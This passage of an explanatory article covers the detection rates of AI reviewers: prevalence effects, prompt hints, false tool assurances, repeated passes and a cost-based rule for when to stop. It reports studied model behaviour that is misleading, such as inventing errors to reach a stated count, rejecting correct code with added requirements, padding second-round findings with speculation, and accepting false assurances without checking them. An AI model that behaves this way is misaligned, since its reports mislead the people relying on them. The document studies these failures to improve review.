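The developers also checked the reviews against the logs and found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points in the reviews. This audit detects unsupported criticism, but it doesn't measure how many problems in the log were left out of the review. To measure that, a tester has to start with the planted flaw and look for it first in the log, then in the review.

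The same check works for any agent that keeps usable notes. Suppose an agent notes the subtle flaw in 60 of 100 contracts whether or not the obvious flaw is present, but reports it in 58 when the obvious flaw is absent and 46 when it is present. The agent noticed the subtle flaw just as often, so the drop happened when it decided what to report. Perhaps the subtle flaw seemed too minor to mention next to the obvious one. Clearer instructions about what to report would probably help more than a longer search.

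Notes can't show everything a model considered, so the model may have given some attention to a flaw that isn't in them. If the review service has a separate step that filters findings, the tester should also save the findings it discards. Otherwise, a flaw that the agent found and the filter removed will look like one the agent never found.

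## How the frequency of flaws, and what a reviewer is told, change detection

Tests of reviewers usually include a high proportion of flawed work. Half the modules in Mahmud's chip test were faulty, and every change in CRBugBench contained a bug. When a team reviews all its work, a much smaller share of it will probably be flawed.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed artifacts that contain a flaw. It changes how likely an artifact is to be flawed despite a clean report, even if the reviewer behaves the same way. It might also change how the reviewer behaves, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

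### The same reviewer at three prevalences

Suppose the reviewer that found 36 of 50 known bugs, a detection rate of 72%, also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound artifacts. For simplicity, assume that each artifact has at most one flaw and that the reviewer either flags the artifact or returns a clean report.

If 100 of 1,000 artifacts are flawed, the reviewer flags 72 of them and passes 28. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound artifacts and passes the other 810. That makes 838 clean reports, 28 of them wrong, so the false omission rate (the share of clean reports that are wrong) is 3.3%. Of the 162 flagged artifacts, 72 (44%) are flawed.

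| Prevalence | Flawed and flagged | Flawed but passed | Sound but flagged | Sound and passed | False omission rate | Share of flagged artifacts that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 140 | 50 | 450 | 23.7% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 72 | 28 | 90 | 810 | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| 1% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 99 | 891 | 0.3% | 6.8% |

The miss rate is 28% in every row. The false omission rate falls only because fewer artifacts are flawed. At 1% prevalence, a program that approved everything would miss every flaw and still have a false omission rate of 1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.7% of this reviewer's clean reports are correct, but 99% of the artifacts were sound to begin with.

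A more informative measure is how much a clean report changes the odds of a flaw. It multiplies them by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate), which here is 0.28 / 0.90, or 0.31. At 10% prevalence, the odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9, or 0.111, and a clean report lowers them to 0.035, a probability of 3.3%. As long as the reviewer behaves the same way, the multiplier is the same at every prevalence, so a team can apply a multiplier measured in a test to its own work. It can't do that with a false omission rate, because that rate changes with prevalence.

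The 95% interval for this reviewer's detection rate ran from 58.3% to 82.5%, which at 10% prevalence gives a false omission rate between 2.1% and 4.9%. Uncertainty about prevalence can have a larger effect. If a team knows only that between 5% and 20% of its artifacts are flawed, the false omission rate could be from 1.6% to 7.2%, even if the detection rate is known to be exactly 72%.

Precision is just as sensitive to prevalence. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a text had a hidden manipulative intention. GPT-4.1's precision was high when half the texts had one, but fell sharply when the calculation assumed that only 5% did. The best results on chip modules would fall too. In Mahmud's test, 98% of the modules Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged were faulty. If only 1% of all modules were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, that share would drop to 36%.

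### Why people miss more when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Targets can be even rarer outside the laboratory. Wolfe notes that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

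Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped images with known cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening center. Radiologists' error rate on those images was more than twice as high as when the images appeared in a set where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security staff and for drivers, who are more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards are rare.

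The main explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. In the formulas below, D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(D) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × (z(D) + z(F))

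For the reviewer in the table, the detection rate D is 72% and the false-alarm rate F is 10%, so d′ is 1.86 and c is 0.35. If c rose to 1 and d′ stayed the same, the detection rate would drop to 47% and the false-alarm rate to 2.7%. At 1% prevalence, the false omission rate would still be only 0.5%, although the reviewer would miss more than half the flaws.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where 1% to 30% of images contained a target and searches where about half did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37).

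People also give up sooner when targets are rare. In an influential model by Wolfe and Van Wert, searchers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for ending the search, and rarity affects both. When people looked for a T among many Ls, they missed about 40% of rare targets and decided sooner that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking suggested that they often ended the search before finding the target.

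Other causes may contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Neither cause has an obvious counterpart in a language model.

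Not every study finds the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe several in which it depended on whether searchers got feedback on their answer after each image. Lyu and colleagues asked novices and experts to identify abnormal blood cells. Both needed stronger evidence to call a cell abnormal when such cells were rare, but only if they got feedback. Song and Wolfe found the same with road hazards. Levari and colleagues found the reverse in a sorting task without feedback, where people broadened their idea of a category as examples became rarer.

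The combined data also showed a larger threshold shift when participants got feedback after every image. Laboratory studies usually give such feedback and most workplaces don't, so Caruso and colleagues warn that these studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals published the striking results and left out the others. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift is well established, but its usual size at work is less certain.

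Attempts to remove the effect also suggest that the threshold is the main problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

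Expectations can have a similar effect without any change in the targets. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave students a letter search in which every screen had one or two targets. They told 45 students that there could be one or two, and 39 others that there could be "up to two," which wrongly suggested that some screens had none. The second group found fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and gave up sooner. With no feedback given, the gap lasted throughout the experiment. The researchers tested one group after the other and did not assign students at random, so some of the gap could have another cause.

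### How prevalence could reach a language model

Unlike a person who has looked at 500 clean X-rays, a language model that reviews each artifact in a new session doesn't remember the earlier ones. The request it receives is the same whether the other artifacts are sound or flawed. The frequency of flaws can therefore affect a model only through its training, earlier reviews in the same session, a statement of how common flaws are, or some other hint in the request.

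No published experiment appears to have varied how common flaws are and measured what a model reviewer then misses. The closest evidence comes from a different task. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open models whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. In some runs the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, and in others as 80%.

The stated rate mainly affected the threshold, which moved in the expected direction in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either rate. Sensitivity changed much less and in no consistent direction.

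The models adjusted by the wrong amount, however. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16, which adds 2.77 on a logarithmic scale. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. After further training to become assistants, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The shift in one assistant model fell by nearly half when the prompt gave the human share first.

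A reviewer that overreacted like this could miss many flaws after being told, accurately, that bugs are rare in a project. Suppose it would give a suspected bug even odds in a project where half the changes have bugs. If it learns that only 10% do, the odds should fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If it shifts the log odds twice as far as it should, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%.

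This is only an illustration, because Laubrock's models were small and often did no better than chance at the task. The assistant models also gave more extreme odds for everything, which explains part of the overreaction.

Telling a model how many flaws to expect can make it report that number. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives examples from a test on mistakes in English writing. GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number, but exactly six when the prompt said there were six, adding trivial or invented problems to reach the total. A Claude model went from reporting 11 errors to reporting two when the prompt said two. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only two when the prompt said five, so models don't always match the stated number. These are single cases and don't show how often this happens.

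Some evidence suggests that earlier work in a session also affects whether a model flags errors. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that a model checking reasoning became less ready to flag errors when its context included earlier auditing and repair. It got no better at telling correct work from incorrect work. The shift was useful in that test because it removed false alarms. The study did not vary how many errors the earlier work contained, so it does not show that rare flaws make a model more lenient.

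### An experiment that would settle it

A team could test for a low-prevalence effect in its own reviewer by showing it the same flawed artifacts under different conditions.

1. Choose 100 short artifacts with one known flaw each, and make a repaired copy of each. These 200 artifacts are the test items.
2. For the baseline, give the reviewer each item in a new session and do not mention how common flaws are.
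3. To test the effect of a session, have the reviewer work through 50 other artifacts first. Prepare versions of this session in which 25, five or one of the 50 are flawed, which gives prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Save each session after the fiftieth review, then continue from the saved copy with a single test item.
4. To test the effect of a stated rate, give the reviewer each item in a new session and tell it that 50%, 10% or 2% of the artifacts are flawed.
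5. In every condition, measure the detection rate on the flawed items and the false-alarm rate on the repaired copies.

Continuing from saved sessions keeps one test item from influencing the next and requires far fewer reviews. With ten sessions for each prevalence, the team needs 1,500 reviews to build the sessions and 600 to test the items. It should spread the test items over the ten sessions, because one unusual session could otherwise distort the result. The replies in the sessions should also be about the same length, or the sessions with more flaws will also contain more text.

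The frequency of flaws in a session and the rate the reviewer is told need separate tests because they may affect detection differently. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that, in people, expectations from experience and from instructions affect a search in different ways. Feedback strengthens the prevalence effect in people, so the team could also run sessions in which the reviewer learns after each artifact whether it was right.

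Suppose the detection rate is 72% after a session with many flaws and 58% after a session with one. If the false-alarm rate also falls, from 10% to 4%, then d′ is nearly the same (1.86 and 1.95) and the reviewer has raised its threshold for reporting a flaw. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ drops to 1.48, and the reviewer has become worse at telling flawed artifacts from sound ones. It may be reading less carefully. If the reviewer is an agent, a log with fewer turns spent searching could confirm this.

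Until someone runs such a test, starting a new session for each artifact is safer. A long-running agent that works through a queue in one session is most like a tired screener, and this is the case with the least evidence.

### Hints about the code

Reviewers often get information about an artifact, such as who wrote it or whether it passed an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how such hints affect eight models. They used 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw and the repaired version of each, and changed only the wording around the code.

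The table compares an alarming hint with a reassuring one for three of the models. The hints about consequences were a warning that a missed flaw could cause a breach and a reminder that clearing safe code avoids delays. The earlier verdict was "vulnerable" or "safe," and the author was a new junior developer or a principal security engineer. Each cell gives the change in the detection rate, then in the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

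| Hint | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | +21.5 / +21.7 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +19.9 / +20.6 |
| Earlier verdict | −9.3 / −10.9 | +28.1 / +32.4 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Author | −4.4 / −5.8 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +3.8 / +3.4 |

Detection and false alarms moved together almost everywhere, so the hints changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. The reassuring sentence about consequences reduced detection the most, by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. A team that adds "avoid false alarms" to its instructions could therefore miss many real flaws.

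The models were poor at this task to begin with. Half the functions were flawed, and in the tests of author descriptions, only 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged had flaws, about what random flagging would achieve. A reviewer with better evidence may be harder to sway.

Other studies found that what a model is told has less influence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most models judging whether content was safe kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples after getting extra context. They changed their verdicts more often on unfamiliar material. In Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, telling two models that a paper came from a famous or an obscure institution had no clear effect on how many errors they found.

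### False assurances and false alarms from a tool

A specific claim about the code can have a different effect from a general hint. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. The notes listed risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array, and the checks that protected them.

The researchers then falsified some of the notes, writing that the missing check was present in flawed functions and absent from repaired ones. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, which separates the effect of the falsehood from the effect of having notes at all.

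False assurances made several models miss more flaws. Deepseek-chat's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%. The researchers then tested seven newer models, and detection fell significantly in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model setups. They raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% to 79%.

The models' answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It usually looked for and found a check that a note said was missing, but it often repeated a note's claim that a check was present without verifying it. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was usually able to catch false assurances but often didn't verify them during the review.

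This resembles premature stopping, where the model stops searching one operation because a note suggests there is nothing to find. It also shows that a simple shift in threshold can't explain every effect of context, since such a shift would have made the models follow false alarms about as readily as false assurances.

The size of the effect varies. On a later set of functions, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by only six points, which could be due to chance. Across all the sets, the average drop was eight points for deepseek-chat and for the one other model with enough data. The models also saw each function without the rest of the program. The researchers invented the false notes, and a real tool's mistakes might be harder to spot.

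**Instructions to be skeptical did not reliably help.** Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the original functions. On new functions the gain was only seven points and no longer significant. Removing all assurances did not solve the problem either, because it lowered detection by ten points when the assurances were true.

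A separate checking step worked better. One request compared every note with the code, and the reviewer then saw which notes the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, the step raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. It did no harm when the notes were true. A second model improved by only six points, which could be chance.

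A team that gives its reviewer test results, scan reports or another reviewer's approval should therefore check the reassuring statements first, because alarming ones are more likely to get checked anyway.

### Instructions to check more, and their price

Asking a reviewer to check specific things can raise its detection rate. Alharbi inserted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 machine-learning papers. Given an ordinary request for a review, two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also told them to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with the text, the models detected 22.2%.

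The models still missed more than three quarters of the errors. The instruction also named the places where Alharbi had put many of them, so it may have helped by directing the search. It may also have lowered the models' threshold for reporting an error, and detection rates alone can't distinguish between these effects.

Experiments on short programs show how high the false alarm rate can be. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, five models received a task description with either a correct program or a buggy one, and had to judge whether the program met the description. They had to answer only yes or no under one prompt, add an explanation under another, and add both an explanation and a corrected program under a third.

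On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain and fix any problem, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 73.2% of the correct ones. With the longer prompt, it caught four more bugs but rejected 77 more correct programs. Half the programs in the test were buggy, and the tradeoff would be worse in ordinary work, where bugs are rarer. If 100 of 1,000 programs had bugs, GPT-4o would catch about two more bugs with the longer prompt and reject about 420 more correct programs.

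The study calls this tendency overcorrection. In nearly half of the wrongful rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the description. It rarely rejected a correct program for its style or speed.

Asking for more detail affected models differently. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its verdict on the same tasks, it rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones. Newer models don't necessarily overcorrect either, at least on small pieces of code, since Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely did so in Mahmud's chip test. But the results are a good reason to test every prompt change on sound artifacts as well as flawed ones, including changes that ask for longer lists of findings.

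### Why makers accept more misses

False alarms are a bigger problem for a product than for a benchmark, because a larger share of the artifacts a product reviews are sound. When 50% of artifacts are flawed, 88% of those flagged by the reviewer in the first table are flawed. When only 10% are flawed, most of its flags are wrong. If people stop reading a reviewer's flags, it can't help them catch flaws, so Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision in the reviewer that OpenAI shipped.

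They chose the opposite for the automatic checks they use while training models to write code. They want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms, because no person has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in ordinary use often has to guess what the developer intended.

Raising the threshold to gain precision increases the miss rate slightly when flaws are common and greatly when they are rare. The table below shows the effect of requiring that 80% of the artifacts flagged by the reviewer from the first table be flawed. The calculation keeps d′ at 1.86 and assumes that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed artifacts and one for sound ones.

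| Prevalence | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 86% | 14% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 30% | 70% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 0.006% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.98% |

At 10% prevalence, the reviewer has to miss 70% of the flaws to keep its flags this reliable. At 1%, it has to miss almost all of them, and a clean report barely lowers the chance of a flaw. The figures in the last row are only a rough guide, because real evidence won't follow bell curves exactly. But the tradeoff also appeared in practice in AACR-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained precision but lost about three quarters of its detections when it worked through Claude Code.

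A more able reviewer escapes some of this cost, for instance by running the code to turn a weak suspicion into a confirmed bug.

**A single precision target is too strict for the worst flaws.** Under OpenAI's rule for what is worth reporting, the more damage a flaw would do, the less confidence is required to report it. If verifying a finding takes five minutes and a false alarm does ten minutes of damage, a flaw that would do eight hours of damage is worth reporting above 3% confidence. Even at 1% prevalence, 6.8% of the artifacts flagged by the original reviewer are flawed, so its flags would be worth checking if they all concerned flaws that serious. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance between catching flaws and raising false alarms through instructions for a whole repository or one part of it. A team could use a low threshold for payment code and a high one for an internal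 test script, and measure the miss rate separately for each.

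## Getting more out of a review and deciding when to stop

A team that knows its reviewer's miss rate can try to lower it by changing the request, letting the model reason for longer, repeating the review, adding a second model, splitting up the work or supplying tools. Most of these options cost money or add false alarms, and a change that helps one model may not help another.

### Asking for a longer, ranked list

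The easiest way to get more out of a review is to change the request. Yang and colleagues' comprehensive prompt asks for a fuller list of findings, ranked by severity. They expected it to help because the agents already ranked findings well. When a review identified the known bug, the bug was among the first three findings 89% of the time.

The table compares this prompt with five multi-agent set-ups, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. In self-refinement, a second agent improves the first agent's review. In the pooled set-ups, a coordinator merges several independent reviews into one list. In the last set-up, a coordinator divides the work among sub-agents. By default, GPT-5.6 Sol's top five findings included 57.3% of the bugs, and it listed 3.1 findings per review.

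| Set-up | Change in detection, points | Cost, compared with default | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive prompt | +5.3 | 0.9 times | 4.6 |
| Self-refinement | +2.2 | 2.1 times | 3.6 |
| Three pooled reviews, same model | +3.5 | 3.6 times | 3.9 |
| Five pooled reviews, same model | +4.7 | 5.5 times | 4.1 |
| Three pooled reviews, different models | +2.5 | 3.5 times | 3.4 |
| Sub-agents | +1.2 | 3.6 times | 3.6 |

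The multi-agent set-ups gained 2.8 points on average at 3.68 times the cost. The comprehensive prompt gained nearly twice as much and cost slightly less than the default, although each review took about 50% longer. Five pooled reviews produced a shorter final list than one review with the comprehensive prompt, so the coordinator may have discarded real bugs while merging the reviews.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.8 points from the comprehensive prompt at 1.1 times the cost. Claude Opus 5 gained only 1.4 points, even in its top ten. Over 100 changes, Opus 5 would catch one or two more known bugs but produce nearly 380 more findings to check. Yang and colleagues suspect that newer models have already learned in training to do what the prompt specifies.

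Adding a single sentence to the reviewer's instructions can also have a large effect. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested reviewers on short Python functions that had all passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. Telling the reviewer to find what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty functions it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct functions it wrongly flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

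### Naming the kinds of flaw

The benchmark of scientific papers shows how much of a long prompt's benefit comes from just listing what to look for. Besides the short 27-word prompt and the long 5,946-word one, Zubeldia and colleagues tried a 471-word prompt that only named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each.

Each cell in the table gives the detection rate on the astrophysics papers, followed by the share of findings on clean papers that the judges called false.

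| Reviewer | 27 words | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% / 7.4% | 53.1% / 16.7% | 61.0% / 3.5% |

Naming the kinds of error produced almost all of Claude Opus 4.7's gain in detection, but also many more false alarms, mostly about mathematics. The detailed instructions brought the share of false alarms back down to between 3% and 6%. They did not always improve detection, since GPT-5.5 caught fewer errors with 5,946 words of instructions than with 471.

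On the machine-learning papers, the extra detail did not reduce false alarms in the same way. The 471-word prompt raised detection by 12 to 38 points for the three models working without tools, and 11% to 21% of their findings on clean papers were false. With the longest prompt, 11% to 23% were false. A checklist is therefore an easy way to catch more flaws, but a team can't assume that more detailed instructions will control the false alarms the checklist causes.

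### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. In CRBugBench, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna caught about 36% of bugs at the low setting and 57% at maximum, which cost 23 times as much. It already caught 55.9% at the extra-high setting, one step below maximum.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents audited whole software projects. It used 20 projects as they stood in January 2025 and 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Raising Luna's effort from low to extra-high increased its detection rate from 5.3% to 17.3% and the total cost from $8 to $131. The number of findings more than tripled, while the share that matched a known bug stayed near 7%.

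A panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs and confirmed 84% of those outside the answer key, so that low share doesn't mean most findings were wrong. Extra effort seems to have produced more findings of about the same quality. Luna at extra-high effort also slightly outperformed the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, for about a fifth of the price.

### Splitting a large artifact

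When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole project in one session, it reported only a handful of problems. Luna produced 65 findings across all 20 projects and caught 0.9% of the known bugs. The researchers then split the projects into 740 small sets of files and gave each set its own session, with the rest of the project still available. Luna's detection rate rose to 5.8%, then to 7.6% when they added background documents, the full text of the files and a map of which functions call each other.

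This cost $15 instead of $1, still far less than using the highest effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 0.6% to 7.9% when its cost rose from $94 to $421.

Splitting is less useful when the artifact fits comfortably in one review. In CRBugBench, where each artifact is a single code change, sub-agents caught 6.0 percentage points more of the bugs that people found after merging but 3.7 points fewer of those found before merging. Dividing a contract by clause is also risky, because a reviewer that sees only one of two contradictory clauses may miss the contradiction. PROBE limited this problem by giving its sessions access to the whole project.

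### Tools and ordinary programs

Tools help only if the reviewer uses them. With the 5,946-word prompt, Claude Code caught 12.0 percentage points more of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers than the same model without tools, and 16.4 points more of the mathematical errors. Claude Code cost about $1.73 per paper, while the models without tools averaged $0.55. On machine-learning papers, tools made no significant difference. With the 27-word prompt, Claude Code caught fewer errors in both fields than the same model without tools.

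An ordinary program can catch some of the errors that a language model misses, without adding false alarms. Dong tested this on 140 faulty and 140 clean tables of scientific data. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables and none of the clean ones. A language model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they caught 112. The model missed every table with duplicated rows, which a program can find easily, but it caught some mixed-up units and swapped columns that the program had missed.

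The program and the model also complemented each other on reported results. The program, which traced each number to its source, caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere, but the model flagged 23 of those. Teams should therefore automate the checks they can state as exact rules before paying for more model reviews.

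### Why another pass finds something new

In early 2026, a team that maintains storage software for Linux used Claude Opus 4.6 to review about 100,000 lines of its code. The model seemed to stop after finding a certain number of problems. When the developers fixed those and ran the review again, it found new ones. By the last run, it was finding almost no real problems, and most of its reports were false alarms or trivial complaints.

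Repeating a review can find something new even if nobody has fixed anything, because a model doesn't always reach the same verdict on the same evidence. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten runs of the same security scan with GPT-5 mini, each of which produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together the runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one. In 97.6% of the cases where one run lacked a finding that another had made, the model had examined the same place and dismissed it.

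On average, three scans recovered 75.8% of all the problems the ten scans reported, and five recovered 85.7%. Some of those reported problems may be false, so these percentages are not detection rates.

Models that repeat a review tend to find obvious flaws again but report doubtful ones inconsistently. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a security company, models ran the same review five times. Of the flaws they found that the company's own scanner had also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of their other findings, only 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared in just one. Repeating a review will therefore add few flaws of the kind the reviewer already catches reliably.

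Dong found that one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of 110 faulty functions. Eight separate readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. More than half of the faulty functions went undetected in every reading by three families of models. Two model judges judged that the instructions for most of those functions didn't specify the correct behavior, which more readings can't fix.

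### Why new findings may be noise

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second round of review is worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In two versions, the second reviewer saw questions from the first round, with or without answers from a separate session playing the author. In another, it started afresh, and Song pooled its findings with the first reviewer's.

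| Procedure | Detection rate | Precision | New real errors in round two, per artifact | New false alarms in round two, per artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 52.9% | 29.7% | – | – |
| Second review with questions | 59.1% | 19.7% | 0.34 | 3.94 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 20.4% | 0.37 | 3.24 |
| Fresh second review | 62.0% | 16.8% | 0.43 | 4.47 |

The second round found more of the planted errors, but each one came with about nine to twelve false alarms. Song suggests that a model asked to look again has often already reported the easy errors but is still being asked for findings, so it fills the list with speculation. In a pilot, some second reviewers also criticized the author's answers instead of the artifact.

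Song concludes that one round is best because it had the highest F1 score, but a team that cares more about misses than false alarms may reasonably disagree. If there are nine false alarms for every real error, a new finding has a 10% chance of being right. Under OpenAI's rule, and assuming the same time for checking and for false alarms as before, such a finding is worth reporting only if a correct one would save more than 140 minutes. A second round could easily be worthwhile for payment code but a waste of time for a slide deck.

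The ratio may also be too pessimistic. Song counted any finding outside the answer key as false, even if it described a real flaw already in the artifact. A manual check of 20 borderline findings found only false alarms, but the sample was small, and most findings outside the key in PROBE were real. Song's precision figures also penalize duplicates, which are common when two reviews cover the same material. Without that penalty, precision would be 34% for one review and 24% for the two pooled reviews, a smaller but still clear drop.

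**Repeating a review can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how a team combines the findings.** Pooling all the findings reduces misses. Keeping only those that several reviews agree on reduces false alarms, but discards the rare findings that help pooling catch more flaws. In PROBE, pooling five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised its detection rate from 15.9% to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna raised the share that matched known bugs from 7.0% to 10.5%. Song's best F1 score, 0.393 against 0.376 for a single review, came from keeping findings that at least two of three independent reviews had made.

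### Adding a second model

Reviews by two different models should miss fewer flaws than two reviews by the same model if the models tend to miss different ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on the same 30 artifacts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 matched 64 (42.7%).

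But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have favored it, because software matched findings to errors partly by shared words. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in one of the compared runs were in English. A small second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better on its own than the original model.

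Other results on combining models are also mixed. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with each of four other models on 150 code samples. Every pair had a lower F1 score than Haiku alone, because the second model mostly repeated Haiku's correct findings and added its own false alarms. But in the astrophysics papers, the two reviewers that caught the largest shares of citation errors caught the same ones barely more often than chance would predict. If their detections were independent, the two together would catch about 61% of those errors, compared with 46.7% for the better one alone.

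The added false alarms matter more when flaws are rare. In Dong's test, pooling 20 readings from three families of models caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. Those rates are 18 and 20 points higher, respectively, than with eight readings by one model. If 100 of 1,000 functions were faulty, the larger pool would catch about 18 more of them and wrongly flag about 180 more correct ones.

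A team can decide whether a second model is worth adding by counting, in its own test set, the known flaws that only the second model catches and the clean artifacts that only it flags.

### A rule for stopping

A team should decide when to stop by looking at how many new, real flaws each pass adds. It should not wait for an empty report, because a reviewer can nearly always produce another finding.

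1. Before starting, choose the reviewer, the prompt and the limit for each pass, and run every pass in a new session.
2. After each pass, remove duplicates and have someone confirm the new findings, by running a test where possible.
3. Plot the number of new confirmed flaws for each pass. If the team repairs flaws between passes, count any flaw that a repair introduced separately.
4. Estimate how many flaws the next pass would add, and compare the harm they would do with the cost of the pass.
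5. Record why the review ended.

Suppose four passes over a billing program add 12, 5, 2 and 1 confirmed flaws, for a total of 20. Suppose also that each pass costs $10 to run and each new finding costs $10 of a developer's time to check.

| Pass | New findings to check | New confirmed flaws | Cost of the pass | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | $170 | $14 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | $130 | $26 |
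| 3 | 10 | 2 | $110 | $55 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | $110 | $110 |

Most of the cost is in checking the findings, so a price based only on the model's fees would make further passes look far too cheap. Each pass found about half as many new flaws as the one before, or slightly fewer, so a fifth would be expected to find about half a flaw. Let n be the expected number of new flaws, H the average harm that one would do if it escaped, and C the cost of the pass. Another pass is worthwhile if:

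n × H > C

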